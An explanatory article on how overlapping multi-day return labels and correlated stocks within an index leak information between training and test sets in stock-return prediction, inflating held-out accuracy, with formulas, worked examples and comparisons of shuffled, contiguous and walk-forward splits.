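# Overlapping return labels and correlated stocks: how they inflate held-out accuracy in financial prediction

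## The prediction task and its held-out test

Financial return prediction means using past market data to forecast how far, or in which direction, a stock's price will move over the coming days. Most recent work fits a machine learning model to some historical examples and tests it on others that were not used for fitting. The score on these other examples, called the held-out score, is used to estimate how the model would perform in real trading.

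A held-out test can measure forecasting ability only if its examples are new to the model. In stock data they often aren't, even when no example appears in both the training and held-out sets. Return labels that span several days overlap in time, and stocks in the same index rise and fall together, so held-out data can largely repeat the training data. This inflates the score, sometimes enough to make a model with no forecasting ability look good.

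### Rows, features and labels

In a return-prediction dataset, each row stands for one stock on one day. The row's features are numbers that an investor could have worked out by the end of that day, such as the stock's average return over the past month. Its label is the quantity that the model must predict about the days afterwards. Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a public prediction tournament, distributes data in this form. According to its documentation page, *Data*, the labels measure a stock's performance over the next 20 or 60 market days.

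The label comes from the forward return, which is the price change of the stock over the days after the moment of prediction. The number of trading days it covers is the horizon, H. Write $r_t$ for the daily return, the change in closing price from day t−1 to day t as a fraction of the earlier price. The forward return on day t is then

$$R_t^{(H)} = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+H}.$$

Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define their label as this sum in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, a test on 14 large US companies. Other researchers compare the closing prices on days t and t+H directly, and some subtract the return of a market benchmark, as Sanderink (2026) does in *When Alpha Breaks*. Compounding makes the sum and the direct comparison differ slightly. The sum has the advantage of showing that a label consists of H separate daily returns.

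Modellers forecast returns because price levels are too easy to forecast with a small error. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, point out that using today's closing price to forecast tomorrow's gives a very small error but is useless to a trader.

The features of a row are complete on day t, but its label is not known until day t+H. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026), a mathematical study of how to split such data, includes this distinction in its definitions. With a 20-day horizon, a model that makes its first prediction at the close of day 1,001 can be trained only on rows up to day 981.

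### The running example

The running example has 100 stocks from one index and 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. The average correlation between two stocks' returns over the same days is 0.3. The horizon is 20 days, and the label is "up" if the forward return is positive and "down" otherwise. The features are averages of the stock's own daily returns over the past 5, 10, 20 and 60 days. So the row for one stock on day 1,000 has features from days 941 to 1,000 and a label from days 1,001 to 1,020. One row per stock per day makes 250,000 rows, minus about 8,000 at the start and end of the period, where the 60-day average or the label is incomplete.

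These proportions are realistic. Sanderink's dataset has up to 100 US stocks, 2,277 trading dates and a main horizon of 20 days.

In a pure-noise variant of the example, a random-number generator supplies the daily returns. The returns average zero and are independent from day to day, but the stocks still correlate at 0.3 within a day. Past returns therefore hold no information about future ones, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A testing procedure that regularly gives a higher accuracy on this data is faulty.

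### Training, validation and test sets

The modeller divides the rows into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as deeper and shallower decision trees. The test set should play no part in either step, and the published score should be the model's score on the test set.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) followed a careful version of this in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, a large comparison of forecasting models on daily stock returns. For benchmark models with settings to tune, they chose the settings once, on a validation block from the end of the historical sample, and kept all rows from the same date on the same side of the split. They then held those settings fixed for 23 test years.

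A single test set uses only part of the data for scoring. In k-fold cross-validation, the modeller splits the rows into k equal parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. The score is the average over the k runs. With five folds, the running example has 200,000 training rows and 50,000 test rows in each run.

The way rows are assigned to folds matters more than the number of folds. A shuffled split assigns rows to training and test sets at random, regardless of date. A contiguous split uses an unbroken block of dates as the test set. A walk-forward test trains the model only on dates before each test block, and the blocks move forward in time. The table shows all three for the running example, with the 2,500 days divided into five blocks.

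| | Days 1–500 | Days 501–1,000 | Days 1,001–1,500 | Days 1,501–2,000 | Days 2,001–2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled split, any fold | train and test mixed | train and test mixed | train and test mixed | train and test mixed | train and test mixed |
| Contiguous split, third fold | train | train | test | train | train |
| Walk-forward test, first step | train | train | test | unused | unused |
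| Walk-forward test, second step | train | train | train | test | unused |
| Walk-forward test, third step | train | train | train | train | test |

Under the shuffled split, a typical day has about 80 of its 100 stocks in the training set and 20 in the test set. There is also about a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one of a test row's neighbours in time, meaning the same stock one day earlier or one day later. Under the contiguous split, only rows near the edges of the test block have such neighbours in the training set, though the model still trains on dates that come after the test. Only the walk-forward test puts the model in the position of a real trader, who has only past data. Rahimikia and colleagues used a yearly version, in which models trained on data from 1990 to 2000 and forecast 2001, then trained on data to 2001 and forecast 2002, and so on up to 2023.

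### Accuracy, information coefficient and Sharpe ratio

Accuracy is the share of test rows for which the model gets the direction right. It means little without the base rate, the share of rows that are "up". At a horizon of 30 days, Mostafa and colleagues' model was right 57.0% of the time, but always guessing "up" would have been right 59.9% of the time. At 365 days the model's accuracy rose to 97.6%, against 97.8% for always guessing "up". The test period ended in mid-2016, after years of rising prices, and nearly every long-horizon return in it was positive.

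The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between predicted and realised returns. Practitioners usually compute it across stocks on each date, then average over dates. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), a paper on automated search for trading signals, defines it this way. A rank IC correlates the ranks of the predicted and realised returns instead of their values, so that a few extreme returns don't dominate. For a single price series, the correlation is computed over time instead.

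Accuracy and IC are connected. If predicted and realised returns both have mean zero and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. The chance that both are negative is the same. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026), a paper on training objectives for return models, adds the two and gets

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

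This is a rule of thumb, because real returns are not normal and don't average exactly zero. An accuracy of 51% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03, 60% to about 0.31, and 80% to about 0.81.

The Sharpe ratio measures a trading strategy, while accuracy and IC measure the forecasts behind it. It is the strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually stated per year. A ratio computed from daily returns is converted to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. A strategy with an average daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1% has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

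A Sharpe ratio depends on many decisions besides the forecast. *Towards Financial World Modeling* (2026) lists six of them, including which stocks to hold, how to weight them, how often to trade and how much of the gap between buying and selling prices the trader pays, so it treats IC as the steadier measure of what a model has learned.

### What honest models achieve

The walk-forward test by Rahimikia and colleagues covers 18 million stock-days in the United States. Their strongest conventional model predicted the direction of the next day's return, in excess of the interest on cash, with 51.16% accuracy. A model designed for general time series reached 51.36% after they trained it from scratch on financial data. Some linear models got slightly above 51.8%.

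Before trading costs, the model with 51.16% accuracy had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 in a portfolio that each day bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. A small edge in accuracy adds up over thousands of stocks and daily trading. At a trading cost of 40 basis points (0.4%), however, every model in the paper's cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

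Sanderink's results are closer to the running example. Over 109 walk-forward test periods between 2016 and 2025, the average rank IC at the 20-day horizon was 0.064. By the rule of thumb, that is about 52% accuracy at picking the stocks that beat the benchmark. This may overstate the method's accuracy, since the stocks come from a fixed list of companies with a connection to AI. The average rank IC also fell from 0.072 in the years to 2023 to 0.010 in the final period from 2024 on, so even a test without any leak doesn't guarantee similar results in later markets.

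People with far better information do no better. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which a wealth-management firm showed people the front page of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the stock market. The participants picked the right direction 51.5% of the time, and about 45% lost money.

A claim of 80% accuracy over 20 days would need a correlation of about 0.8 between forecast and outcome, more than ten times the value Sanderink measured. A rising market could account for part of that accuracy by raising the base rate. For the rest, a flawed test is a much more likely explanation than a discovery. In *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, Gui (2024) suspects that flawed tests explain several published results.

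### Why the test data must be independent

If a finished model is tested on rows that come from the same kind of market as its training rows but are otherwise unconnected to them, its held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further rows of that kind. The estimate becomes more precise as the number of independent rows grows. This holds for any model, even one that nobody understands.

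The held-out test fails once the test rows depend on the training rows. A model that only stores its training data and gives each new row the label of the most similar stored row will score very well if the test rows are near-copies of training rows. But it can't predict tomorrow's label this way, because the labels of the near-copies of tomorrow's row aren't known yet. Li ran this kind of model on pure noise, using a 20-day label and a single series of 3,000 days. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an IC of 0.32, equivalent to an accuracy of about 60%, although the true IC was zero.

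Shuffled cross-validation is legitimate if the samples are independent and each label resolves immediately, as Li notes. When rows depend on one another, shuffling is a problem because it spreads that dependence over the whole test set.

Leakage is information that reaches the model in training but would not be available in real use. Inflation is the part of a held-out score that comes from leakage and would vanish in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, the complex models lost their apparent advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old method.

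Overfitting by repeated trials also inflates scores and is easy to confuse with leakage. Suppose a modeller tries 100 unrelated models on the pure-noise data, using a flawless walk-forward test with no leakage, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point. Some models will score well by chance. By Li's approximation, the best of N trials can exceed its true accuracy by up to about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. For 100 trials that is about three standard errors, so the best model may score 53%.

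To reduce the bias from picking the best of many models, it helps to count the trials and hold back a later stretch of data that is not used for any choice. A better split does not reduce this bias. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) applies the held-back data check to models tuned on white noise, and the winners score close to chance. Leakage, by contrast, can inflate the score of a single model tried only once. The two problems compound, since picking the best of many models on a leaky test tends to pick the one that exploits the leak best.

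Numerai's tournament avoids leakage because, as its *Scoring* page explains, modellers submit predictions first and the fund scores them on the returns of the following 20 or 60 days. A researcher with only historical data has to imitate that separation. Two properties of stock data make this difficult even when every feature is correctly dated. Labels that span several days overlap, and the returns of different stocks over the same days are correlated.

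## How overlapping labels link neighbouring samples

In the running example, a stock's label on day 1,000 depends on its returns from day 1,001 to day 1,020. Its label on day 1,001 depends on its returns from day 1,002 to day 1,021. For any day t, the two forward returns are

$$R_t^{(20)} = r_{t+1} + (r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+20})$$

$$R_{t+1}^{(20)} = (r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+20}) + r_{t+21}$$

The bracket is the same in both lines and holds 19 of the 20 daily returns. Moving one day forward drops one return and adds another, so the forward return changes by $r_{t+21} - r_{t+1}$. If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation is about 9% for its 20-day returns but only 2.8% for this change. The up/down label therefore flips only when the 20-day return was already fairly close to zero.

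López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, compares samples with overlapping labels to a laboratory accident. Someone spills blood from each patient's tube into the next nine tubes, so that tube 10 holds the blood of patients 1 to 10 and tube 11 that of patients 2 to 11. A researcher looking for the causes of high cholesterol then no longer knows each patient's cholesterol level. The accident also invalidates any test that assigns tubes to training and test sets at random, because nearly every tube in the test set shares blood with several tubes in the training set.

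### From shared returns to matching labels

Labels that are d days apart share H − d daily returns, as long as d is smaller than H. In the pure-noise variant of the example the daily returns are independent, each with the same variance σ². The covariance of two sums of independent returns is σ² for every return that appears in both, so here it is (H − d)σ². Each label has variance Hσ². Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

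$$\text{corr}\left(R_t^{(H)}, R_{t+d}^{(H)}\right) = \frac{H-d}{H} \ \text{ for } d < H, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } d \ge H.$$

At a 20-day horizon, the correlation between two labels of the same stock is 0.95 when they are one day apart, 0.5 when they are ten days apart and 0.05 when they are 19 days apart. Overlap links each row to 38 other rows of the same stock, 19 before it and 19 after. Li describes overlapping labels as giving memory to returns that have none. Real returns are slightly correlated from day to day, but that barely changes these numbers.

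For up/down labels, the question is how often two correlated returns have the same sign. The formula that converts an IC into an accuracy, known as Sheppard's formula, answers this under the same assumptions, with ρ as the correlation between the two returns. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Take two independent standard normal variables, a and b, and plot them as a point in the plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The variables $a$ and $\rho a + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,b$ have correlation ρ. The sign of each depends on which side of a certain line through the origin the point lies, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos ρ. The signs differ only if the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together make up a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. So

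$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Putting the label correlation into this formula gives the accuracy of a rule that copies the up/down label of another row of the same stock. The table shows this accuracy for pure noise, where no forecast can beat 50% without leakage.

| Horizon | Copied row 1 day away | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
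|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 days | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 60 days | 94% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 73% |

A rule that uses neighbours on both sides does better. At the 20-day horizon, the average of the forward returns one day earlier and one day later has a correlation of about 0.975 with the return in between, and has the same sign about 93% of the time. All these figures are higher in a rising market, since most labels are "up".

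This overlap doesn't help a trader, who doesn't yet know the labels of neighbouring samples. On day t, the newest complete label is the one for day t − 20. It shares no daily returns with the label being forecast, so if returns are pure noise, copying it is right half the time.

### Why an irrelevant feature looks predictive

A model can copy a neighbouring sample's label only if its inputs let it match the two samples. Modellers seldom include the date as an input, but some features identify neighbours almost as well. López de Prado describes a leak that requires both overlapping labels and slowly changing features. If the features X are similar on days t and t + 1, and the labels are too, a model trained on one of the two rows is likely to predict the other's label correctly, "even if X is an irrelevant feature".

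The features in the running example are of this kind. The 20-day average returns on days 1,000 and 1,001 share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95, by the same formula as for the labels. For the 5-day, 10-day and 60-day averages, the correlations between consecutive days are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98. When the returns are pure noise, all four features are unrelated to the row's own label.

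Suppose that day 1,000 is in the test set, day 1,001 is in the training set, and the stock rises 6% over the 20 days after each. In training, a flexible model learns that this combination of four averages goes with "up". The test row has nearly the same combination, so the model predicts "up" and is right. But it has learned only what happened to this stock around day 1,000. When similar combinations turn up three years later, it will again predict "up" and be right half the time. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this, because the test rows come from the same period as the training rows.

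A feature can lead the model to a neighbouring row without having any economic meaning. A simple counter of trading days would do this more reliably than any of the averages. The leakage also distorts the choice of features, because a modeller who ranks them by how much they add to a leaky score will favour the slow ones, which locate a row in time more precisely. López de Prado warns that such leakage leads to false discoveries, where an irrelevant feature appears useful.

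Whether neighbouring samples look similar also depends on the model. If the inputs are the 60 most recent daily returns in order, the list for day t + 1 is the list for day t shifted by one place. If the returns are pure noise, the two lists look unrelated to a method that compares them place by place, even though they share 59 of their 60 numbers. A network that looks for patterns anywhere in the sequence could detect the shared stretch, so even fast-changing inputs could link neighbouring samples.

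Even with slow features, Li's nearest-neighbour model reached an IC of 0.32 on pure noise, well below the 0.95 it would get by always copying the adjacent day's label. This is partly because the row with the most similar features isn't always an adjacent one.

### Which models exploit the overlap

A model can benefit from the overlap only if it can fit small groups of training rows separately. A nearest-neighbour model does this by design. A decision tree with no depth limit keeps splitting until all the rows in each leaf have the same label, so a leaf can hold just a few adjacent days of one stock. A logistic regression on four features fits only five parameters to all 200,000 training rows, so it can't predict "up" around day 1,000 without also changing its predictions for thousands of other rows.

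Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how strongly this depends on the model by copying test rows into the training data of up to 2,047 general-purpose datasets and recording the rise in held-out score. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows the average rise divided by its standard deviation across datasets, at a duplication rate of 10%.

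| Model | Standardised inflation | What limits or helps memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.37 | treats features as independent within each class |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | one coefficient per feature |
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.78 | limited depth and a penalty on large values, by default |
| Random forest | 0.90 | averages many trees, each grown on a different sample |
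| Nearest neighbours | 1.01 | stores every training row |
| Decision tree without a depth limit | 1.11 | fits every training row exactly |

The gap also widened as the copies became more common. At a rate of 5%, the unlimited tree gained 0.011 more than logistic regression on the raw score, and at 30% it gained 0.064 more. Roth's copies were exact, while overlapping labels produce near-copies whose labels sometimes differ, so the sizes of these gains don't carry over to stock data, though the order of the models probably does. Roth tested no neural networks, but one large enough to fit its training labels exactly can memorise in the same way. Stopping its training early or penalising large weights would limit this.

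The same pattern appears in data with real overlap. In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) trained models to identify 33 fitness exercises from a few seconds of motion-sensor data, recorded from 17 people. When windows started every 0.2 seconds, each 5-second window shared 4.8 seconds with the one before it, about the same proportion as two neighbouring 20-day labels share. Under shuffled cross-validation, nearest neighbours and decision trees scored about 10% higher on average with overlapping windows than with separate ones. Scores hardly changed for naive Bayes and for a method that compares each window with the average of each class. When the researchers tested the models on people who were not in the training set, overlapping windows no longer improved the scores.

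Small linear models are not entirely safe, though. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, 2005) studied regressions that forecast the stock market from a single slowly changing variable, such as the dividend yield. Economists had taken the better fit at longer horizons as strong evidence of predictability. The paper quotes a textbook in which R², the share of the variation in returns that the regression explains, is at most 2% at one month, 14% at two years and 26% at four years.

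Boudoukh and colleagues showed that a similar pattern arises with no predictability at all. Suppose one year has an unusually high return by chance, just after the dividend yield happened to be high. In a regression on five-year returns, that year's return enters five overlapping labels. Because the yield changes slowly, it was high at the start of all five periods, so the same coincidence counts about five times. For a variable that changes as slowly as the dividend yield, the expected R² is about four times as large at five years as at one year, even if the yield forecasts nothing. The actual regression coefficients from 1926 to 2004 grew with the horizon almost exactly as expected from chance alone.

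These regressions used the whole sample, with no test set. A shuffled split brings the same problem into the held-out score because the test days lie between the training days, so a slope that fits chance patterns in a period's training days also fits them in its test days. With four features and many training rows, the effect is much smaller than the 90% a copying model can reach. It becomes serious when the features change very slowly and the horizon is a large fraction of the sample.

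### Why longer horizons raise the false accuracy

A longer horizon raises the correlation between adjacent labels, from 0.8 at five days to 0.95 at 20 days and 0.98 at 60 days. It also increases the number of rows whose labels overlap a given label. With a horizon of H days, each stock has 2(H − 1) such rows, so a model can gain from only eight rows at five days but from 118 at 60 days. At the 60-day horizon, a row 20 days away still gives 73% accuracy.

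When the copied row is one day away, the share of wrong labels is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{2}{H}} \approx \frac{0.45}{\sqrt{H}},$$

so quadrupling the horizon halves the errors. An accuracy that climbs steadily with the horizon is what this leak would produce, and a rising market produces it too, by raising the base rate. Dehghani and colleagues saw a similar effect in the exercise data. With separate windows, the scores of nearest neighbours and decision trees fell as the windows got longer. With overlapping windows and a shuffled split they rose.

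Copying an adjacent label thus gives 80% to 94% accuracy on pure noise at common horizons. Gui found similar claims, of 80% to 90% and more, in the stock prediction literature, and suspects that several of these studies shuffled their data before splitting it. Overlap can explain such a score only if the labels cover several days. Gui's own illustration uses one-day labels, and shuffling these doesn't raise a copying model's accuracy on pure noise for a single stock. A score of 85% on next-day direction must have another cause, such as a feature that contains the answer.

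### Where the argument stops

If the features are independent from day to day, a model that compares rows by similarity cannot identify neighbouring days. For a single stock in the running example, a test row's label overlaps those of 38 of about 2,400 other rows. A nearest-neighbour model with such features in effect picks a training row at random, so it picks an overlapping one less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy on pure noise would be about 50.3%. Few real features are this independent. A stock's latest daily return comes close, but averages, valuation ratios and most technical indicators change slowly.

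Ordinary cross-validation is also valid on a time series for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values, if their errors are uncorrelated over time. Li treats this known result as a case in which the model can't exploit the dependence in the data. The condition can hold for one-day returns, but it fails for 20-day forward returns because neighbouring labels share 19 daily returns, so their forecast errors are strongly correlated.

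The modeller can also remove the overlap by keeping only every 20th day. This cuts the running example from 250,000 rows to 12,500, and no two labels of the same stock then share a daily return. Stocks still move together on the remaining days, so a shuffled split of these rows can leak information from one stock to another.

The discarded 95% of rows mostly repeated information in the rows that were kept. In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) simulated linear regressions with and without overlapping returns. When the predictor changed very slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 from one period to the next, estimates from non-overlapping returns were about as precise as those from overlapping returns. With faster predictors, at 0.7 or 0.9, the non-overlapping estimates were noticeably less precise. The overlapping regressions also had the larger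 bias, by up to about 20%, despite having many times more observations. An earlier article, *Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2018), concludes that overlapping returns add only a marginal benefit.

In the running example, this suggests that dropping rows does little harm with the 60-day average and more with the 5-day average. The modeller also has to choose among 20 possible starting days, each of which gives a different score. Reporting the best score would bring back the bias from repeated trials.

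Some labels have no fixed horizon. In the triple-barrier method, which López de Prado recommends over fixed horizons, the modeller sets a profit limit above the current price, a loss limit below it and a maximum holding time. The label is "up" if the price reaches the profit limit first and "down" if it reaches the loss limit first. If time runs out before the price reaches either limit, the label is the sign of the return so far or zero. This resembles how traders close positions, but the label still depends on several days of returns, and the number of days varies from row to row.

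The formula (H − d)/H no longer applies to such labels. With a 20-day maximum, two rows five days apart share no daily returns if the earlier one reaches a barrier after three days. But a single large price jump can give many rows the same label. If the price follows a continuous random walk, with no time limit and with barriers k daily standard deviations above and below the starting price, the barriers of two adjacent rows differ by one day's price change, and their labels disagree with a probability of about 0.4/k. Barriers at four standard deviations, which the price reaches in three to four trading weeks on average, therefore give about 90% agreement, as the fixed 20-day label does.

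A variable end date therefore leaves the leak in place. The number of days between two rows no longer shows whether their labels overlap, so the modeller has to store the date each label was decided.

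## How stocks in one index link training and test sets

Each stock has its own daily return, but much of what moves one stock on a given day also moves the others. A decision on interest rates or a jump in the oil price affects the value of nearly every company, and news about an industry affects every company in it. *Return of the Macro* (Ganti, 2026) describes how investors were sorting companies into winners and losers from AI early in 2026, when the returns of S&P 500 stocks differed widely. In March, investors turned their attention to the war with Iran and the price of oil. Dispersion, a measure of how widely the stocks' returns differ, fell from 38% on 27 February to 25% on 18 March, while correlations rose.

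A simple model describes this well enough for the running example. The return of stock i on day t is

$$r_{i,t} = m_t + e_{i,t},$$

where $m_t$ is a market movement common to all stocks and $e_{i,t}$ is the stock's own movement, independent of everything else. A correlation of 0.3 between any two stocks means that the market movement accounts for 30% of each stock's variance. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the market part has one of about 1.1% and the stock's own part about 1.7%.

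A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for a long sample. *Large-Scale Streaming Portfolio Optimization with Pauli Correlation Encoding* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.278 between the daily returns of 300 S&P 500 stocks from 2013 to 2018. Only 0.3% of the pairs were negatively correlated. In a broader set of 1,601 stocks over the same period, the average was 0.230.

The average correlation varies a lot over shorter periods. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *What's happening to stocks beneath the index* puts it at 0.13 for a three-month window in early 2026, lower than it was 98% of the time since 2022. In *Conditioning on a Volatility Proxy Compresses the Apparent Timescale* (2026), the strength of the common market movement in 237 S&P 500 stocks averaged 0.38 from 2004 to 2023 and peaked at 0.75 during the COVID-19 crisis. This strength and the average correlation rise and fall almost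 in proportion, according to *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices* (2026).

Correlations don't always rise that high when the market falls. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% in one week in November 2026, but the correlations implied by option prices stayed below 0.5 (Kawa, 2026, *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*).

### Copying the labels of other stocks

Two stocks' 20-day returns over the same dates also have a correlation of 0.3, because covariance and variance both grow in proportion to the number of days. By Sheppard's formula, their up/down labels match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π, or about 60%, even when the returns are pure noise that nobody can forecast.

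Many peers together are more informative than one, because their own movements largely cancel out in the average and leave the market movement. The average return of n peers has a covariance of 0.3σ² with the return of the stock in question, where σ² is the variance of one stock's return. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + 0.3(n − 1))/n. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + 0.3(n-1)}{n}}}.$$

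For the other 99 stocks in the index, the correlation is 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 68%. Ten peers give 66%. Adding more peers cannot raise the correlation above √0.3, or about 0.55, because their returns contain no information about the stock's own movement. The table shows how the accuracy depends on the average correlation.

| Average correlation | Copying one peer | Copying the average of 99 peers |
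|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 54% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 78% |

A model tested on the same dates it was trained on can use what it learned from the future returns of other stocks in the index to predict a stock's return, if its features let it recognise the date. A trader can't do this, because those returns are not yet known.

The four averages in the running example only weakly identify the date. They are more alike for two stocks on the same day than for two stocks years apart, but the average squared difference is only 30% smaller, which is too little to pick out one day's 80 training rows from 200,000. If the modeller adds a feature that describes the whole market, such as the index's own 20-day average return or a volatility index, all 100 stocks have the same value on a given day, and hardly any other day has exactly that value. A decision tree can then isolate the date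 and predict its majority label. Market conditions might well affect returns, so modellers have good reason to add such features and can easily introduce this leak by accident.

Peers' labels also overlap in time. The daily returns of stocks i and j have a covariance of 0.3σ² on the same day and zero on different days, where σ² is now the daily variance. Labels that are d days apart share H − d days, so

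$$\text{corr}\left(R_{i,t}^{(H)}, R_{j,t+d}^{(H)}\right) = 0.3 \times \frac{H-d}{H} \quad \text{for } d < H.$$

The table shows the accuracy of copying at the 20-day horizon, again on pure noise.

| Days apart | Same stock | One other stock | Average of 99 other stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% | 68% |
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 67% |
| 5 | 77% | 57% | 63% |
| 10 | 67% | 55% | 59% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

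Within a single stock, each row's label overlaps with those of 38 other rows. Across the index, the labels of 3,899 other rows depend on market movements on at least one of the same days. Under a shuffled split, rows from other stocks add little, because neighbouring rows of the same stock are by far the best source for a model that copies labels. The other stocks matter once the modeller has removed those neighbours. For instance, keeping only every 20th day ends all overlap within a stock, but a shuffled split of the remaining rows still leaves about 80 same-day rows from other stocks in the training set, which allow an accuracy of up to 68%.

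### Three ways to split a panel

A panel is a dataset that covers many units over many dates. A panel of stocks can be split into training and test sets by row, by stock or by date. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024) argue in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* that the right split depends on whether the model will forecast the future of units with a known past or estimate an outcome for units where nobody has recorded it.

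| Test set | Related training rows | Accuracy from copying on pure noise | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | same stock on adjacent days, about 80 peers on the same day | 90% or more | filling gaps in a nearly complete table |
| 20 stocks, all dates | 80 peers on the same day | up to 68% | estimating a stock's return when its peers' returns are known |
| All stocks, one block of dates | none, except near the edges of the block | 50% away from the edges | forecasting a period not used in training |

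A random split of rows suits neither task. Cerqua and colleagues say it is always problematic because it puts the same units and dates in both the training and test sets.

Holding out stocks is a fair test if the model's users will know the peers' returns. Suppose an exchange suspends trading in a company's shares for a month, and a fund needs to estimate what its holding is now worth. The other stocks kept trading, so the fund can use their returns over that month. An accuracy of 68% on the sign of the missing return would then be a fair measure of how well the model does this task, provided the held-out stocks resemble the ones the fund needs to value. Cerqua and colleagues warn that units with missing outcomes are seldom a random sample, and a score measured on large, heavily traded companies may not hold for small ones.

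The same test is misleading for forecasting. If a model is trained on 80 stocks and tested on 20 others over the same dates, its training data reflect how the market moved on every test date, even though they include none of the test stocks. Testing whether a forecasting model also works on unfamiliar stocks requires both new stocks and new dates, for example training on 80 stocks over days 1 to 2,000 and testing on the other 20 over days 2,001 to 2,500. Cerqua and colleagues mention this combined split but caution that it may be too restrictive for some purposes.

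A forecasting test should hold out the same dates for all stocks. The same companies can appear in both the training and test sets, because a trader will be forecasting those same companies. The held-out dates must form a block. If the modeller instead holds out 500 separate days at random, a test row has no same-day peers in training, but the training set nearly always contains the same stock on an adjacent day, as it does under a shuffled split of rows. This problem remains near the edges of a block, so the modeller has to delete every stock's rows for the dates there.

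### How much the split changed scores in county data

Cerqua and colleagues measured these effects on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. Counties resemble stocks in that a national recession hits most of them in the same year. The researchers predicted each county's income per person and whether that income fell in a given year, which happened in about 15% of cases. They ran 480 models, mostly random forests, gradient-boosted trees and simple regressions, varying the split, the predictors and the size of the test set.

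To measure how well the models predicted a fall in income, they used the same ranking score as Roth, on which guessing scores 0.5. Random forests averaged 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without it. The gap was far wider for 2009, the year of the Great Recession, when the scores were 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it. The forest trained only on earlier years therefore did worse than chance at picking out the counties where income would fall.

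The leaky group has two faults, since it includes models that used predictors from the same year as the outcome and models with a random split. In the full results, among random forests that used only earlier years' predictors, the random split raised the average score over all years by about 0.02, less than half of the reported gap. In the 2009 exercise, the split alone made a large difference, as those forests scored 0.71 to 0.79 with a random split and 0.41 to 0.48 with a split by time. This fits the idea that a model gains most from having access to the date when one large event moves most units together. Cerqua and colleagues suggest using such events as a check, because a model that predicts an unforeseeable shock well has probably had access to information from the future.

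When the researchers held out individual counties, the error in predicting income was about the same as with a random split, because each test county still had neighbours from its state in the training set. Holding out whole states raised the average error by about a fifth. For stocks, the closest equivalent of a state is a sector. Holding out a whole sector would prevent links within it from connecting the training and test sets, but market-wide movements would still connect them.

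### Labels relative to the day's average

Many modellers predict a stock's return relative to other stocks instead of whether it rises. The label is the stock's forward return minus the average forward return of all stocks over the same days, or whether this difference is positive. In the simple model above, the subtraction removes the market movement completely. Recognising the date no longer helps a predictor copy the labels of other stocks, and a rising market no longer makes most labels "up".

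The base rate still needs checking, because the share of stocks that beat an average isn't always half. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that 56% of S&P 500 stocks were ahead of the index in early 2026. If that share held all year, it would be the highest for a calendar year since 2022.

The subtraction also links the training and test sets slightly. Each day's relative returns add up to zero across the 100 stocks, so if the 80 training stocks did better than average, the 20 test stocks must have done worse. On pure noise, a model that predicts the training stocks' average for each test stock would be right only about 44% of the time. A held-out accuracy clearly below 50% can therefore also be a sign of leakage.

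Relative labels don't reduce the overlap within a stock, so the correlation between adjacent days' labels is still 0.95. A modeller who switches to relative labels but keeps a shuffled split still has the leak within each stock, which is stronger than the leak between stocks that relative labels remove.

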